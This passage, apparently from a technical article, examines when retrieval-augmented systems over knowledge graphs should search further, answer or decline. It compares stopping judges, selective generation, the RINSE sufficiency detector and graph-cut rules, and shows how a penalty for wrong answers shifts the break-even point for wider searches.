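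Luo tested a judge, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 3,009 examples to state whether the material was sufficient and to list what was missing. Listing the gaps seems to help preserve accuracy. In an early test, a judge trained only to answer yes or no nearly halved the number of searches but lowered accuracy from 36.5% to 31.5%. One trained to list gaps as well lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

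The final judge stopped the search early on only 69 of 800 new questions, and on 27 of those the material didn't yet lead to a correct answer. The other 42 were 14% of the 294 questions where it could have stopped safely. Overall, the judge cut the number of searches from 2,081 to 2,004, or 3.7%, and accuracy fell by 0.625 points. Running the judge also takes computing time, so a saving this small may not reduce the total.

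These results give little reason to expect that better stopping rules would remove many wrong answers. The rules mainly reduce the number of searches. The clearest gains in accuracy came from making an agent continue when it had stopped too early.

### Deciding whether to answer

Once the search has ended, a system still has to choose between answering and declining. Joren and colleagues advise against always declining when the context is insufficient, because models often answer such questions correctly.

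The effect on T depends on how many of the other answers are wrong. If a model has insufficient context for 100 questions and gets 50 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 20, declining all 100 loses 50 right answers to prevent 30 wrong ones, and T on those questions falls by 0.2. If it gets 35 right and 45 wrong instead, declining all 100 raises T by 0.1.

Their alternative, selective generation, combines two signals: *s*, which is 1 if a rating model labels the context sufficient and 0 otherwise, and *c*, the answering model's own estimate of its chance of being right. Logistic regression turns them into one score:

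score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁*s* + w₂*c*))

The weights are learned from questions with known answers. The system answers if the score is above a threshold. Its owner can raise the threshold for medical questions, for example, and lower it where a wrong answer does less harm. The system can therefore answer with insufficient context if the model is confident enough, or decline with sufficient context if the model is unsure.

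The team obtained *c* from a model they could run cheaply by sampling 20 answers and asking the model five times whether each was correct. They asked commercial models for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

Adding the sufficiency label raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when the model answered only the questions where its confidence was highest. On MuSiQue, where the same model answered only 18.4% of questions correctly, the label had zero weight and added nothing.

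The label could come from a much smaller program. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) showed why answering models need such a check in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*. They told 12 models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages, and they refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient passages. Phi-4 answered the fewest questions with insufficient passages, but it also refused 18.3% of those with sufficient ones.

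Their detector, RINSE, reads the question and passages before any model answers, and adds up three scores:

- Coverage measures whether some passage deals with each part of the question.
- Answer span measures whether any passage contains text that a small question-answering model prefers to "no answer".
- Joint reading uses the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that has read the top five passages together.

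A correction offsets the tendency of larger sets of passages to score higher, which would otherwise matter a lot in a wide search. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set, RINSE scored the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time (chance is 50%) and took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question. GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model released in 2026, scored 78.4% when asked directly, but the comparison is unfair to it because it gave only yes-or-no labels. As a result, between 26% and 57% of its pairs were ties, and each tie counted as half right.

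As a gate in front of the 12 models, RINSE lowered the share of cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1% when the retrieved material was insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. Whether the gate is worth using depends on how often the search finds enough material. KERAG's exhaustive retrieval found the necessary information for about 559 of its 578 questions. At the same rates, the gate would withhold about 44 answers with sufficient material and prevent only two without it. After a one-hop search, when about 330 questions probably lack a needed fact, it would withhold about 19 answers with sufficient material and prevent about 41 without it.

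So a check for missing evidence is more useful in a narrow search, where it would make more sense for it to trigger another hop than a refusal to answer. It can do little about the roughly 98 wrong answers that KERAG gave when it had already retrieved the information it needed.

### Looking for competing evidence in the graph

Another signal is how many facts in a graph lie next to the ones that support the answer. *When Does Evidence-Graph Structure Predict Answer Correctness?* (Goswami, 2026) uses this number to decide when to decline. Suppose the question is which country Alice was born in, and the system selects "Alice was born in Paris" and "Paris is in France". If the graph also records a different birthplace for Alice, that fact lies next to the selected ones because it shares an entity with them, and it may support a different answer.

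The method treats each retrieved fact as a node and links facts that share an entity. It then adds up the weights of the links that join the selected facts, *P*, to the others nearby:

cut = sum of *w*ᵢⱼ over all links with *i* in *P* and *j* outside *P*

The system answers only if it can complete the chain of facts and the cut is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, it declines. The calculation needs no training or extra model calls, though choosing a threshold for a target error rate would need questions with known answers.

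The cut was zero in 71 of 400 multi-hop test cases from MemoryAgentBench, and all 71 answers were correct. In those cases, the selected facts were the only ones in their neighbourhood. The 71 cases cover 65 different questions, so the true error rate could be as high as about 5%. A system that answered only these cases would decline the other 82%.

The evidence is weaker at looser thresholds. The area under the curve of precision against the share of questions answered was 0.785, compared with 0.736 for the best rule based on retrieval scores. But when Goswami regenerated the data, the advantage shrank from 0.049 to 0.027, small enough to be due to chance.

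The rule also did worse than score-based rules on several other graphs. On CoDEx-S, a general knowledge graph, the area was 0.373 against 0.543, and it was lower on two graphs built from conversations in time order. Goswami suggests that the links have to join facts that support the same answer, not facts that merely occurred close together. Errors in identifying entities also lower precision. On the subset with the shortest contexts, corrupting 20% of the entity mentions reduced it from 100% to 71.5% for zero-cut answers.

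### The film question under each rule

Suppose that after one hop the model guesses Film D, with an estimated 30% chance of being right. After two hops it answers Film A, with an estimated 80% chance. None of these studies used KERAG's kind of search, so the table shows what the rules imply, not measured results.

| Rule | After one hop | After two hops |
|---|---|---|
| TASR | Searches again, as there is no earlier answer to compare | Searches again, as the answer has changed |
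| HALT | Searches again, as no text supports the claim about earnings | Stops and answers Film A |
| Luo's trained judge | Searches again, with earnings listed as missing | Should stop, but often misses the chance |
| Selective generation | Declines, as context and confidence are both poor | Answers Film A |
| RINSE | Reports a gap, so the system searches again or declines | Reports no gap, so the system answers Film A |
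| Graph cut with a threshold of zero | Declines, as the chain of facts is incomplete | Declines, as other facts mention the same films |

TASR needs a third hop only to check that the answer repeats, and that hop could add thousands of irrelevant triples. The graph cut rejects a correct answer because the films' home earnings and running times are linked to the selected facts. The same would happen with almost any question that compares several entities.

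Now suppose the graph lacks the worldwide earnings for Film A. After two hops, the model has worldwide figures for B, C and D, and it will probably answer Film B. HALT's claims date from before the search, when the system didn't know the titles, so Film B's figure alone might match a general claim about earnings. RINSE could easily miss the gap too, because the material covers every part of the question and contains several plausible answers. A careful rating model might notice that one film has no figure.

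With a knowledge graph, a program can check this without a model. For each film the graph lists under the director, the program can look for a triple giving the film's worldwide earnings. If one is missing, it can search another source or decline to answer.

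## When is searching further worth the extra wrong answers?

The truthfulness score T counts one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer. That may suit film trivia, but someone deciding whether to invest in the director's next film could lose far more from a wrong figure than they would gain from a right one. To allow for this, let λ (lambda) be the cost of a wrong answer, measured in right answers. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and a missing one earns nothing, so the average score per question is

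score = A − λH

With λ = 1 this is T, and with λ = 0 it is plain accuracy.

### The break-even point

If a wider search raises A by ΔA and H by ΔH, the score changes by ΔA − λΔH. The wider search therefore pays only if

ΔA ÷ ΔH > λ

The left-hand side is the number of extra right answers for each extra wrong one, and the search breaks even when λ equals it. (If A rises and H doesn't, the wider search wins whatever λ is.)

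The same rule can be stated as a percentage. Wider search lowers M by ΔA + ΔH, so on balance, the share of newly answered questions that are right is ΔA ÷ (ΔA + ΔH). Searching further is worthwhile if that share is above λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and 75% when λ is 3.

KERAG's exhaustive search gave 84 more right answers and 52 more wrong ones than its one-hop search, so the two score equally when the penalty for a wrong answer (λ) is about 1.6 times the credit for a right one. CacheRAG gave 139 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones with depth expansion than without it, so the two versions score equally at a λ of about 12. The table gives the scores in points per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates.

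| λ | Share that must be right | KERAG, one hop | KERAG, exhaustive | CacheRAG, no depth expansion | CacheRAG, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 58.7 | 73.2 | 58.3 | 82.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 47.5 | 53.0 | 49.1 | 71.2 |
| 2 | 67% | 36.3 | 32.8 | 39.9 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 75% | 25.1 | 12.6 | 30.7 | 48.8 |
| 5 | 83% | 2.7 | −27.8 | 12.3 | 26.4 |
| 9 | 90% | −42.1 | −108.6 | −24.5 | −18.4 |

A system that declines every question scores 0, so a system with a negative score does worse than one that never answers. KERAG's one-hop search scores below zero when λ exceeds 5.2, and the full version of CacheRAG does so when λ exceeds 7.4. CacheRAG's break-even point of 12 therefore has little practical meaning, because both versions score below zero there. On these figures, the wide search is the better choice wherever CacheRAG scores above zero, while KERAG's one-hop search is the better choice when λ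 is between 1.6 and 5.2.

If λ is 2, switching to a better summariser could be worth much more than going back to one hop. KERAG's exhaustive search with DeepSeek-V3 as the summariser had higher accuracy and a lower hallucination rate than the standard one-hop version, so it scores higher at every λ. At λ = 2, it gets 53.8 points, compared with 36.3 for the one-hop version.

### How rough the break-even points are

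A break-even point is a ratio of two differences, and its denominator is often small, so sampling error can change it a lot. If the only changes in KERAG were missing answers that became right or wrong, the 95% interval for its break-even point is about 1.2 to 2.3. Treating the two runs as independent samples widens the interval to about 0.7 to 3.8. Under the same assumption of independence, CacheRAG's break-even point could be as low as 3.8 and has no upper limit, because its true rise in H could be zero.

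Splitting the results makes the ratios even less stable. KERAG's break-even point is 1.8 for popular entities, 1.2 for moderately popular ones and 2.0 for obscure ones. A λ of 1.5 would therefore favor a wide search for popular and obscure entities but not for those in between, a pattern that is almost certainly noise. In CacheRAG, adding breadth expansion to depth expansion gave about 107 more right answers and either two or three more wrong ones, depending on how the published rates were rounded. The break-even point is 54 with two more wrong answers and 36 with three.

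The rule also assumes that a missing answer costs nothing. In practice, the user may have to look up the answer elsewhere. If each missing answer costs μ (mu) points, wider search pays when

ΔA ÷ ΔH > (λ − μ) ÷ (1 + μ)

With λ = 2 and μ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1, so KERAG's exhaustive search is again the better option. Even a moderate penalty for missing answers can reverse the choice.

### The same threshold for a single answer

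Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that benchmarks should state the penalty for errors in the prompt. Their wording tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a probability *q* of being right then expects

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *q* is above *t*. If λ is the penalty, *t* equals λ ÷ (1 + λ), the same share as in the rule for search width. The rule for search width thus applies their test to the average new answer instead of to each one. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to 3 and 90% to 9. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

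Setting the threshold to zero gives ordinary accuracy scoring. Kalai and colleagues point out that this scoring still rewards a guess when a search fails. It would also favour exhaustive search whenever that raised A at all, no matter how many wrong answers came with it.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the published version of this work, that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing a lift's weight limit. They call a question that includes its scoring rules an "open rubric" question. One model can then suit many uses if it answers less often when the stated penalty is higher.

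Judging each answer separately can work better than choosing one search width for every question. Suppose that KERAG's 136 new answers fall into two equal groups, one with 58 right and 10 wrong, the other with 26 right and 42 wrong. At λ = 2, giving all of them scores 20 points lower than the one-hop search, while giving only the first group scores 38 points higher. So a wide search that lowers the score on average may still be worth running if the system can identify which of its answers to withhold.

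Stating the penalty in the prompt may not achieve this. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on short factual questions. The models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but all four still scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of smaller open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) without retrieval and found that they barely respond to the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by only 0.8 percentage points. A developer who saw only the 91% might conclude that the models were following the threshold, when they were responding to the option to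 abstain.

Moon then applied the threshold outside the model. A program prompted the model to assess whether its own answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the probability was high enough.

| Threshold | Answered when the prompt offers "I abstain" | Answered with the outside threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% |
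| 75% | 9% | 17% |
| 90% | 8% | 4% |

The outside threshold clearly scored higher at 50%, but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of. The method also depended on fitting the conversion on suitable questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set with many obscure entities, the result at 75% was worse than declining every question. A developer who uses this method after a wide graph search should probably fit the conversion on answers from that search, since a curve fitted to one-hop answers could overrate the answers that the wider search adds.

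### Hallucination as a share of what?

H is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all questions, but other tests use a different denominator. The choice of denominator can change how much searching further seems to raise the rate of wrong answers, and even whether it seems to raise it at all.

| Wrong answers as a share of | KERAG, one hop → exhaustive | CacheRAG, no depth expansion → full |
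|---|---|---|
| all questions (H) | 11.2% → 20.2% | 9.2% → 11.2% |
| questions answered | 16% → 22% | 14% → 12% |
| questions not answered correctly | 27% → 75% | 22% → 64% |

For CacheRAG, the wide search looks slightly worse by the first measure, slightly better by the second and dreadful by the third.

The second measure shows how far a user can trust the answers the system gives. It doesn't count unanswered questions, so a system that answered one question correctly and declined the rest would get a perfect 0%.

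The third measure is how often a system gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. It is misleading for comparing search widths because the group of failed questions changes with the width. KERAG's wide search shrank that group from 239 questions to 155 by answering 84 more correctly, and it answered most of the remaining questions wrongly. A system that got 99 questions right and one wrong would get the worst possible score on this measure, 100%.

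Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses the third measure as its "hallucination rate". Its benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer without retrieval. In the firm's results, which predate the newest models, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate at 17%, followed by another version of it at 22% and MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 25%.

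A rate of 17% doesn't mean that the model gets 17% of all questions wrong. To convert such a rate into H, it has to be multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly:

H = rate × (1 − A)

If the rate is 50%, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly has an H of 10%, and one that answers 40% correctly has an H of 30%. The rate is meant to show what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so it makes more sense here than in a comparison of search widths. But a KERAG result of 75% and an Omniscience result of 17% come from such different tests that comparing them would tell us very little.

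The benchmark also has an overall index from −100 to 100. According to Artificial Analysis, the index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining, and a score of 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The index is T multiplied by 100, so its λ is 1.

### Searching further only when the answer is missing

Most of the benefit of wide search comes from questions that a narrow search leaves unanswered. One compromise is a cascade, which searches one hop first, keeps any answer it gets, and widens the search only if the reply is "I don't know". For KERAG, a cascade would widen the search for 174 of the 578 questions. That should save time on the other 404, though the 174 would need two attempts.

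Whether the cascade would also improve the answers depends on how the wide search would change the answers to those 404 questions. If it leaves them unchanged, the cascade gives the same results as searching widely every time. The cascade can do better only if the wide search fails on some questions that the one-hop search got right. It can also do worse, because it keeps wrong one-hop answers that the wide search would have corrected. For example, if the model guessed Film D from the four titles, the cascade would stop before retrieving the earnings.

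The table shows three invented sets of changes. Each matches KERAG's published totals for both search widths and assumes that the cascade's second attempt gives the same answer as the wide search alone.

| What the wide search does to one-hop answers | Cascade: right | Cascade: wrong | Cascade: missing | Cascade: T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes none of them | 423 | 117 | 38 | 0.529 |
| Turns 20 right answers wrong | 443 | 97 | 38 | 0.599 |
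| Turns 20 wrong answers right | 403 | 137 | 38 | 0.460 |

In the second case, the cascade beats the wide search by 0.07, more than the wide search gained over one hop. In the third, it does worse than one hop alone. KERAG's totals only narrow the cascade's result to somewhere between 358 and 513 correct answers, though both extremes are very unlikely.

A cascade gains 1 + λ points for each right answer that a wide search would have turned wrong, and loses the same amount for each wrong answer that a wide search would have corrected. Both the gains and the losses are therefore larger when errors are penalized more heavily. Luo's tests showed that searching wider in text does turn some right answers wrong, though the rate could be quite different for a graph.

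A cascade also needs a model that abstains when it doesn't have the answer. KERAG's one-hop version gave 65 wrong answers, none of which would trigger a wider search. A summariser trained to answer every question would rarely trigger one, so the cascade would be little more than a one-hop system.

CacheRAG is a cascade with a different trigger, a completeness check that runs before the summariser answers. For the film question, this check could prompt a wider search before the model guessed from the titles. But Sun and Chen didn't test a version that always expands the search, so the effect of the trigger is unknown.

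### What to record before choosing a setting

Anyone who runs such a system can settle most of this by answering the same questions at each search width, with the same summariser, and saving every result. The most useful record is a table of how many questions moved between right, missing and wrong:

| One-hop result | Wide: right | Wide: missing | Wide: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | no change | favours the cascade | favours the cascade |
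| Missing | favours searching further | no change | counts against searching further |
| Wrong | counts against the cascade | counts against the cascade | no change |

These nine counts are enough to calculate the score of each width and of the cascade for any λ. Running one width twice also helps, because some answers may change between identical runs, and those changes could otherwise be mistaken for effects of the wider search.

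The same log should record retrieval recall for each question, before and after any filter. If an answer went from missing to wrong even though the summariser's input contained the necessary facts, the summariser needs improvement. If the input lacked those facts, the system should have searched elsewhere or declined to answer. KERAG's recall of 96.7% is for exhaustive search only, so its published results can't distinguish these cases at one hop.

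Results by question type could support different settings for different questions, such as one hop for birth dates and two for comparing films, but it is hard to get enough questions of each type. KERAG's test set has only 9 that need heavy post-processing. Sun and colleagues started the search from both entities in comparison questions, which raised accuracy from 81.7% to 85.0% and lowered H from 11.7% to 10.0%. With 60 comparison questions, that is two more right answers and one fewer wrong. A rule based on differences this small needs checking on new questions.

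Even the overall choice of search width can require a larger test than KERAG's. At λ = 2, its one-hop search leads by about 3.5 points per 100 questions, but the margin of error on that lead is about 6 points, assuming no answers switched between right and wrong. Reducing the margin to the size of the lead would take around 1,600 questions. When λ is this close to the break-even point, though, choosing the wrong width loses only a few points.
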